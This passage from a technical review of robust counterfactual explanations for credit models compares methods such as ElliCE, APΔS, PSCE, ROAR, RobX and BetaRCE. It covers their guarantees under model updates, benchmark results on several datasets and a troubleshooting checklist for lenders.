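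Real updates also aren't random draws from a box. If a lender tightens its policy, many weights move together in the direction that lowers scores. That update may fall in the 0.5% that the certificate doesn't cover, even if the lender is likely to make it.

The 99.9% confidence also applies only to a single test. If a search tests 20 unsafe candidates before it stops, the chance that at least one passes wrongly can approach 2%. A lender can keep the overall risk at 0.1% across 20 tests by drawing only about 600 more samples per test.

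Marzari and colleagues replaced the exact test in the repeated integer-programming search with APΔS, which gives a weaker guarantee. This reduced the average distance between an input and its counterfactual by 10% to 64% across four datasets. The current network gave the desired outcome for all the resulting counterfactuals, but for only 62% to 88% of those from ROAR.

### Changing only the last layer

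A network's last layer is a linear model whose features are the outputs of the last hidden layer, called the embedding h(x). ElliCE, the method by Turbal and colleagues, keeps the earlier layers frozen and applies its ellipsoid of accurate models, ½ δ·Hδ ≤ ε, to the last layer's weights θ. With h(x) in place of x, the worst-case score becomes

θ·h(x) − √(2ε · h(x)·H⁻¹h(x)).

For the log loss, H is the sum of σ(1 − σ)·hhᵀ over the training cases, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix, where σ is the predicted probability of approval. Turbal and colleagues define the training loss as an average over n cases, so the sum over cases should be divided by n, but their printed formula omits this. With 1,000 cases, the omission could make the ellipsoid up to 32 times too narrow and the protection too weak.

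In the two-unit network, the embedding is (x₁, x₂) when both features are positive, and θ = (1, −1). If H is the identity matrix and ε = 0.02, the worst-case score of (2.1, 2) is 0.1 − 0.2·2.9 = −0.48. The first feature has to rise to 2.67 for the point to pass. But an update that moved each first-layer weight by 0.1 in the worst direction would lower the score of (2.67, 2) to −0.27, even with the last layer unchanged. ElliCE's guarantee does not cover such an update, and ordinary retraining changes every layer.

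For a linear model, h(x) = x, so the worst-case score is concave in x and the points that pass form a convex set. ElliCE finds the point in that set with the smallest squared L2 distance from the original input, and exactly one such point exists. In a network, the worst-case score is still concave in h and the passing values of h still form a convex set, but the inputs x that map into that set can form separate regions.

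Suppose a network has one feature, x, hidden units max(0, x − 1) and max(0, −x − 1), output weights of 1 and an intercept of −0.5. It approves an applicant when the hidden units sum to at least 0.5, so the approved region is convex in terms of the hidden units. It is not convex in terms of x, because the network approves values at or above 1.5 and at or below −1.5. An applicant at 0 has two equally close counterfactuals, and a gradient search that starts there has no direction to follow because the network's gradient is zero. Turbal and colleagues therefore claim validity for networks, but not uniqueness or the theorem that similar applicants get similar advice.

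Turbal and colleagues tested ElliCE on groups of networks with nearly the same training loss, including some made by adversarially perturbing the weights. They counted a counterfactual as robust only if every network in the group gave it the desired outcome. On a diabetes dataset with adversarial perturbations, 98% of ElliCE's counterfactuals were robust, compared with 31% for ROAR and 8% for PROPLACE. ElliCE's counterfactuals required changes 73% larger than ROAR's, which explains part of the difference. The comparison also favours ElliCE because they selected the test networks by training loss, which ElliCE also uses to define its own set of networks.

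The version of ElliCE that searches past cases had a smaller advantage over interval abstractions in robustness and a much larger one in speed. On credit data from FICO, a credit-scoring company, 100% of its counterfactuals passed, compared with 96% for interval abstractions, and they required slightly smaller changes to the input. It took 1.8 seconds instead of 242, and on the reoffending data it was 685 times as fast. It is faster because its formula for the worst case needs one matrix inversion per model and no integer program.

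### Distance between weights or change in behaviour

In *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, Hamman and colleagues question whether an uncertainty set should limit weight changes. Networks with very different weights can make the same predictions, as the (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) networks do. Jiang and colleagues concede that retraining from scratch can move the weights arbitrarily far, so no realistic radius covers the change.

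Hamman and colleagues instead let the weights change by any amount, but assume that a new network's output at each point equals the current output on average and varies little near the training data. According to the survey by Jiang and colleagues, the method of Hamman and colleagues looks for a counterfactual with high approval probabilities both at the point itself and at random points around it. It requires only the network's predictions.

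The assumption of no average change is strong, and it fails if the lender becomes stricter with everyone. The method can also fail under weight changes that barely affect the training loss. In the tests by Turbal and colleagues, none of its counterfactuals for the FICO data stayed valid on all the adversarially perturbed networks, though 99% of those for the German credit data did.

Marzari and colleagues give an example to show that bounded weight changes need not satisfy Hamman and colleagues' assumption. The network's output is 0.52, and they state that the average over a box of radius 0.3 is higher, but it is slightly lower, at 0.5199. The two definitions therefore differ, but this example shows almost no practical difference.

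A set based on training loss partly answers the objection. Suppose a hidden unit's output becomes ten times larger and the weight leaving it ten times smaller, so every prediction stays the same. The entry of H for that weight grows a hundredfold, which cancels the larger output in h·H⁻¹h. Apart from the effect of the small identity term, ElliCE therefore gives both networks the same worst-case score, whereas a box of fixed radius gives them very different scores. ElliCE still measures the loss on old data and leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so it does not cover every network that behaves similarly.

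### A bound for Bayesian networks

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each, and it averages its predictions over that distribution. Duell and Fan (2026) use such a network in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* to build PSCE (Probabilistically Safe Counterfactual Explanations). Their search favours counterfactuals whose predicted probability of the desired decision is high on average and varies little across the distribution.

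Their guarantee limits how far the distribution can move, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. If the average probability is at least p before the update, then afterwards it is at least

p − 2√(KL/2).

A counterfactual with p = 0.95 therefore stays above one half if the divergence is below 0.101. The factor of 2 is unnecessary because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the average can change by at most the total variation distance between the distributions, which never exceeds √(KL/2). Removing the factor raises the limit fourfold, to 0.405.

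Even this limit is strict for a network with many weights, because the divergence adds up across them. Suppose 1,000 independent weights have normal distributions, and an update shifts each mean by the same fraction of its standard deviation. A divergence of 0.405 then allows each mean to shift by less than 3% of its standard deviation.

Duell and Fan tested the bound by adding 1% of the training data at a time and updating only the last layer, with a learning rate of 0.00001. On a breast cancer dataset, the divergence stayed below 0.0005. The bound guaranteed a probability of at least 0.968, and the actual probabilities were above 0.997. They report that the bound is informative only when learning rates are this small. The bound suits a lender that makes frequent minor adjustments to its model, but the lender would still have to estimate the divergence of an update before making it.

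### Access, guarantee and scale

| Method | Access needed | Guarantee | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | All weights | Valid for the whole box if it passes, but may fail safe counterfactuals | About the work of two predictions |
| RNCE | All weights, training data | Valid for the whole box | Up to 11 minutes for 20 applicants on small networks |
| PROPLACE | All weights, training data | Lowest cost in its region among those valid for the whole box | Did not finish on one dataset within 8 hours |
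| APΔS | All weights | Valid for at least a share R of the box, with a stated confidence | 1,378 predictions per test |
| ElliCE | Last-layer weights, embedding, training data | Valid for an ellipsoid of last-layer weights | Under 2 seconds per counterfactual |
| PSCE | Distribution over the weights, training data | Lower bound on the average probability, given the KL divergence | Informative only for very small updates |

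None of these methods applies to tree ensembles. For a deep network, a lender can save time by combining the first four. The lender runs interval propagation first, because a counterfactual that passes is proven safe for every network in the box. If the counterfactual fails, random sampling may find a network in the box that rejects it, which proves it unsafe. Only the counterfactuals that remain undecided need an integer program.

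## Testing counterfactuals on models that have really changed

A lender can test whether counterfactuals survive a real update by computing them on the original model and submitting them to the updated one. This test also works for updates outside the uncertainty set. According to the survey by Jiang and colleagues, researchers have run such tests by retraining models on shifted data, on different portions of the same data, from new random starting points, and incrementally.

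### The test procedure

1. Divide the data into separate parts for training the current model, tuning the counterfactual method, updating the model, and testing.
2. Train the current model and compute one counterfactual for each rejected person in the test part. Do any rounding now, store the result in its original units, and leave it alone from then on.
3. Train changed models of every kind the lender expects, with a couple of dozen of each. None of them may have helped to choose the radius, λ or any other setting.
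4. Record how often each changed model's decisions on the test part differ from the current model's.
5. Submit every stored counterfactual to every changed model.
6. Repeat the whole test with several current models.

Original units matter because a changed model may standardise income with a new average, so "half a standard deviation above average" would mean a different income. Step 3 prevents a method from scoring well just because someone tuned it on the models used to test it.

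The results need four separate numbers:

- Coverage is the share of people who receive an answer. Getting x0 back unchanged does not count.
- Base validity is the share of answers that the current model approves.
- Validity after update is the share of those approved answers that a changed model also approves, averaged over the changed models.
- Cost is the average distance from x0 among the answers that the current model approves.

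Multiplying the first three gives the end-to-end validity, which is the share of requests that end in working advice. If each is 90%, the product is 73%, so 27 people in 100 get no working advice even though every score looks good. Cost should be read alongside base validity, because a method that fails the people furthest from approval leaves them out of its average cost.

Step 6 guards against false precision. With 250 people and 200 changed models, a single current model yields 50,000 checks, but they all depend on that model's peculiarities. In the benchmark by Kostrzewa and Zięba, APΔS, which samples random weight changes, had an average coverage of 90.4% on breast cancer data. The standard deviation between the five current networks was 19.8 points, which is possible only if one network accounted for most of the failures and APΔS found no answer for over 40% of that network's cases.

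Low validity after update does not always mean the advice was bad. Dutta, Long and colleagues (2022) prove in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles* that for any tree ensemble there is another that rejects every counterfactual in a given dataset. They argue that after a drastic change, such as an economic shock, one might want the old and new advice to differ. But when they removed only one record from the German credit data and retrained a boosted-tree model, 27% of the closest counterfactuals failed. The disagreement rate from step 4 helps to distinguish a drastic change from a small one.

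### ROAR's own tests

Upadhyay and colleagues tested ROAR on three pairs of datasets. For German credit, the changed model was trained on a corrected version of the current model's records. For small-business loans, the current model was trained on loans up to 2006 and the changed model on loans up to 2012. For student grades, the current model was trained on data from one Portuguese school and the changed model on data from two. The standard method in the table is Wachter and colleagues' method, which had a base validity of at least 0.98 throughout. All costs are L1 distances.

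| Data and model | Standard: cost | Standard: valid after update | ROAR: cost | ROAR: base validity | ROAR: valid after update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, logistic regression | 1.02 | 0.54 | 3.13 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Small business, logistic regression | 3.57 | 0.31 | 3.14 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Students, logistic regression | 8.37 | 0.29 | 10.88 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| German credit, 3-layer network | 0.55 | 0.47 | 1.83 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
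| Small business, 3-layer network | 3.78 | 0.52 | 4.90 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Students, 3-layer network | 10.09 | 0.48 | 21.05 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

ROAR's counterfactuals survived more often in every row, usually at a higher cost. The result most favourable to ROAR is for logistic regression on the small-business data, where its counterfactuals had a lower cost than the standard method's and raised validity from 0.31 to 0.98. However, the standard method's counterfactuals had a higher cost than necessary there. An integer-programming method with no protection against model changes found counterfactuals valid for the original model at a cost of 1.50, half of ROAR's, although only 16% of them survived.

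The student result for logistic regression depends heavily on how the search measures cost. Validity after the update rose from 0.67 to 0.91 when costs were learned from simulated comparisons between features. On the German credit data, a causal method with no protection against updates reached a validity of 0.93 at a cost of 4.73, so a larger change to the input can sometimes keep a counterfactual valid without a worst-case calculation.

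For the networks, much of the trouble comes from LIME. The same integer-programming method, run on LIME surrogates, gave valid advice to only 16% of the German credit applicants, even before any update. ROAR-LIME's margin raised that to 78%, so part of the protection against model changes was compensating for errors in the surrogate.

Upadhyay and colleagues measured validity after the update over all counterfactuals, including those that the current model rejected, which is why the integer-programming method's validity could rise from 16% before the update to 31% after it. For ROAR-LIME, scores of 0.78 and 0.72 mean that between 50% and 72% of the counterfactuals worked on both networks, and the published averages do not narrow this range.

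The datasets make these tests easier and less realistic in some ways. Each fold had only one changed model, and for the loans and the students its training data included the kind of records used to train the current model. The German credit models used only four features and were right about 70% of the time, which is no better than approving everyone, because 70% of the people in that dataset are good risks. The small-business models were right almost 100% of the time, probably because their features included the date and amount of any loan written off as a loss. Lenders don't have that information when someone applies for a loan, and applicants couldn't act on advice to change it.

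### Eight kinds of model change

Kostrzewa and Zięba's 2026 benchmark avoids several of these weaknesses. They used four datasets: breast cancer diagnoses, diabetes diagnoses, wine quality ratings, and the HELOC credit data from FICO. For each dataset they trained five networks, each with two hidden layers of 32 units. From each network they built eight kinds of changed model, 25 of each, for a total of 4,000. They tested every method on the same 3,093 requests.

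| Kind of change | How the changed models differ | Test decisions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | Random resample of the training cases | 4.92% |
| Architecture | Different width or depth | 4.69% |
| New initialisation | New random starting weights | 4.57% |
| Label update | 1%, 5% or 10% of training labels flipped | 3.69% |
| Training configuration | Different optimiser, learning rate or weight penalty | 3.10% |
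| Data addition | 25% to 100% of a reserve of new cases added | 2.18% |
| Data deletion | 1%, 5% or 10% of training cases removed | 1.87% |
| Bounded weight change | Random changes of at most 0.001 to 0.05 per weight | 0.95% |

The bounded weight changes, the kind min-max methods assume, were random, so they were much milder than the worst case within the same bounds.

The next table gives end-to-end validity, averaged over all eight kinds of change, and then cost, which is the average change per feature in units of that feature's median absolute deviation. Robust Bayesian Recourse is the method of Nguyen and colleagues that uses labelled samples instead of a linear surrogate. The nearest-neighbour baseline returns the closest past case that the current network approves.

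| Method | Breast cancer | Diabetes | Wine quality | HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 67.8% / 1.16 | 58.6% / 0.45 | 60.2% / 0.31 | 52.0% / 0.44 |
| Nearest neighbour | 94.8% / 1.55 | 85.9% / 1.20 | 82.0% / 0.72 | 83.1% / 0.86 |
| ROAR-LIME | 94.6% / 1.23 | 90.8% / 1.31 | 67.8% / 0.41 | 86.2% / 0.48 |
| Robust Bayesian Recourse | 77.1% / 1.10 | 81.7% / 0.54 | 75.7% / 0.33 | 65.2% / 0.49 |
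| APΔS | 53.1% / 0.69 | 83.5% / 0.28 | 95.5% / 0.24 | 93.8% / 0.36 |
| RNCE | 98.5% / 1.57 | 97.9% / 1.34 | 98.9% / 0.86 | 99.2% / 0.95 |
| BetaRCE | 97.0% / 1.86 | 99.3% / 1.13 | 97.1% / 0.53 | 97.7% / 0.92 |
| RobX, median threshold | 99.9% / 1.92 | 100% / 1.36 | 99.9% / 0.80 | 100% / 0.96 |
| RobX, strict threshold | 100% / 2.62 | 100% / 2.32 | 100% / 1.30 | 100% / 1.37 |

The first row shows that counterfactuals near the decision boundary are fragile. No kind of model change altered more than 5% of decisions on average, yet almost half of the standard counterfactuals on HELOC failed.

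ROAR-LIME did best on the breast cancer data, where no other method with an end-to-end validity above 90% asked for so small a change. On HELOC it cost about 10% more than the standard method and raised end-to-end validity from 52% to 86%, but APΔS was both cheaper and more reliable. On wine quality it did worse than the nearest-neighbour baseline, although it asked for smaller changes. Its coverage was 100% everywhere, so all its failures fall into two groups:

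| Data | Base validity | Valid after update, among those valid today | Failures per 100 requests before any update | Further failures after an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 99.7% | 94.9% | 0.3 | 5.1 |
| Diabetes | 97.3% | 93.2% | 2.7 | 6.5 |
| Wine quality | 72.8% | 93.1% | 27.2 | 5.0 |
| HELOC | 93.0% | 92.7% | 7.0 | 6.8 |

On every dataset, updates caused ROAR-LIME to fail on between five and seven requests in every hundred. Failures on the current network ranged from almost none to 27 in every hundred. Reporting only the validity after update would give 93.1% for wine quality and leave out that more than a quarter of the advice had never worked.

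### Why the other methods did better or worse

APΔS shows the risk of choosing a radius from the wrong kind of update. On the breast cancer data, 94% of its counterfactuals survived bounded weight changes, but only 11% survived a new initialisation and 16% a new architecture. Its radius came from simulated updates that each made one pass through a sample of the reserved cases. Breast cancer had only 57 of these, so each update took eight training steps in batches of eight. The optimiser, Adam, moves a weight by at most roughly its learning rate per step, here 0.001, so eight steps can move it by about 0.008. The measured radius was just under that, at 0.0075 to 0.0077, so it mainly reflected the number of steps and would hardly have changed with different data. The larger reserves for wine quality and HELOC allowed over 80 steps and gave radii of 0.034 to 0.050, and about 95% of the counterfactuals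 on those datasets survived.

The results for RNCE, which uses an interval test to choose among past cases, suggest the opposite. Its radius was only 0.005, far smaller than the distance between independently trained networks, yet at least 95% of its counterfactuals stayed valid under every kind of change on every dataset. The nearest-neighbour baseline searches the same past cases without the test. Adding the test raised end-to-end validity by 4 to 17 points and increased the counterfactuals' distance from the original inputs by 1% to 19%. A small radius can therefore help select points well inside the approved region, even when it is much too small to prove anything about retraining. Kostrzewa and Zięba warn that a different retraining procedure could invalidate many of the same counterfactuals without contradicting RNCE's guarantee.

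RobX, the method of Dutta and colleagues, queries the current model at random points around a candidate counterfactual. The candidate's stability score is the average approval probability at these points minus the standard deviation. RobX moves the candidate towards a safe past case until the score passes a threshold. The guarantee for past cases assumes that a new model's expected approval probability for such a case exceeds the case's stability score. If the threshold is 0.8 and the standard deviation of the approval probability between new models is at most 0.1, the chance of rejection is at most 10%.

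Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango (2024) introduced BetaRCE in *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change*. The method trains a sample of updated models and moves a counterfactual until enough of them give it the desired outcome to support a stated probability of survival. Kostrzewa and Zięba required a survival probability of at least 90%, with 95% confidence, and used 32 models. At these settings all 32 must give the desired outcome, since a single failure brings the lower bound on the survival probability below 90%.

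BetaRCE had an advantage in the benchmark because the 32 models it sampled were bootstrap retrainings, one of the eight kinds of change tested, although none of the 32 was used to score it. Its counterfactuals also held up under the other kinds, with at least 91% valid in every combination of dataset and change. The guarantee covers only the kind of change in the sample. When Stępka and colleagues sampled models retrained with new random seeds and tested on bootstrap retrainings, validity averaged 81% with one of their two starting methods and 87% with the other.

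RobX's near-perfect scores depend on its threshold. In *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski (2026) tested it on logistic regression as well as networks. On HELOC with logistic regression, when RobX used the lowest threshold that worked on the current model, only 43% of its counterfactuals survived bootstrap retraining. The highest such threshold raised this to 99.6%, but also increased the L1 distance from the original input from 1.30 to 4.68. With BetaRCE, 90% survived at a distance of 2.70. Dutta and colleagues suggest raising the threshold on a small validation set until validity stops improving much, as long as the distance is still acceptable.

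### Objective, radius or surrogate

ROAR-LIME's failures on the current network cannot come from an update, so the worst-case objective is not directly responsible for them. The surrogate is the most likely cause. Kostrzewa and Zięba chose λ for the highest base validity on up to 25 validation cases, so the 72.8% base validity on wine quality is probably close to the best any λ could achieve with that surrogate and optimiser. They also used 20,000 LIME samples, four times the default, so random sampling error is unlikely to explain the failures. A linear surrogate that fits the network badly near the counterfactual would produce them with any number of samples.

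Another test on the diabetes data suggests how much the implementation matters. Stępka and colleagues found that only about 41% of ROAR's answers survived, against the 91% end-to-end validity in the later benchmark. The average L1 cost was 10.9. The dataset has eight features, each scaled from 0 to 1, so two people in it can be at most 8 apart, and the average answer lay outside the range of the data. The survival rate was also almost the same for new architectures, bootstrap retraining and new seeds. If updates had caused the failures, three such different kinds would probably have given different rates. The current network more likely rejected many of the answers already, but the comparison does not report base validity. Stępka and colleagues searched for the most robust combination of radius, learning rate and norm, but they list no values of λ among their settings.

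The optimiser may also be at fault. Kayastha and colleagues compared their greedy algorithm with ROAR on a model trained on shifted data, varying the radius from 0.02 to 0.2. The greedy algorithm often achieved higher validity after the update at a lower cost, and its validity often approached 100% when λ was small, while ROAR's did not. Both methods did worse on neural networks than on logistic regression. Since the two methods share an objective, this is fairly good evidence that the objective works on linear models if it is solved properly. However, the comparison used only one changed model per dataset, so it does not show how exact min-max counterfactuals fare under many different updates.

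Kostrzewa and Zięba's benchmark cannot fill this gap, because all its current models are networks. Every ROAR result in it combines the min-max objective with LIME and gradient descent. The radius was always 0.1, so the results do not show whether a larger one would have prevented the five to seven failures per hundred after an update. Tuning λ for base validity also worked against ROAR, because Kostrzewa and Zięba broke ties by keeping the value with the lowest cost, which tends to give the thinnest margin. The later test with logistic regression could have separated the surrogate's effect from the objective's, but it did not include ROAR.

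The baselines also don't include a plain safety margin. Dutta and colleagues tested one with boosted trees on HELOC by requiring an approval probability of 75% instead of 50%. Of the resulting counterfactuals, 98.9% survived retraining on the other half of the data, at an L1 distance of 1.13 from the original inputs. Applying RobX to the same search without the margin gave 100% survival at a distance of 1.52. The margin produced much less realistic counterfactuals, but it needs no uncertainty set. A min-max method is worth its extra complexity only if it outperforms such a margin at the same distance.

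A lender could separate the causes with a few extra runs on its own data. It would train a logistic regression and a network, solve the min-max problem for each with both ROAR's loop and an exact algorithm, and add a plain margin for comparison. Varying the radius and the margin gives each method a curve of validity against distance from the original input. If the exact algorithm does well on the logistic regression but badly on the network, the problem is the surrogate. If it does no better than the plain margin on either model, the uncertainty set adds nothing useful.

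### A checklist for a disappointing result

The quickest way to find a fault is to check each counterfactual first with the worst-case test on the linear model or surrogate, then on the real model in use today, and finally on the changed models. The first check that fails narrows down the cause.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The method returns x0 unchanged | λ is too large, or no point can withstand the radius | Lower λ; if that fails, reduce the radius and tell the applicant how much protection is left |
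| The answer fails the worst-case test on a linear model | λ is too large, or the loop stopped early | Use an exact algorithm and lower λ until the answer passes |
| The advice changes every feature slightly | Small optimiser steps that the cost term has not undone | Use an exact algorithm or proximal gradient descent |
| The surrogate approves the answer but the real model rejects it | A poor local fit, or probabilities used as logits | Check the scale, then refit near the decision boundary |
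| A new random seed gives different advice | Sampling error in LIME, or two features that are about equally good | Average several fits and offer both options if the real model approves them |
| Feature values lie outside the range of the data | The search has left the region where the surrogate fits | Set limits on each feature and on the total change |
| The answer works today but fails after one kind of update | The radius comes from a milder kind of update | Measure the radius on updates of that kind, or use BetaRCE with a sample of them |
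| Validity after update falls as the radius grows | The penalised search no longer reaches points that pass, or the surrogate is leading it too far | Lower λ for each radius and query the real model |
| Validity after update is high but few applicants get working advice | The score leaves out missing answers and those the current model rejects | Report coverage, base validity and end-to-end validity |
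| Validity is high but the cost far exceeds that of a past case that passes the same test | λ is too small, or the optimiser has stopped far from the best solution | Raise λ as far as the worst-case test allows, or offer the past case |
| Even answers with wide margins fail, and many ordinary decisions have changed too | A drastic change in the data or in lending policy | Honour earlier advice for a fixed period, or warn applicants that it may lapse |
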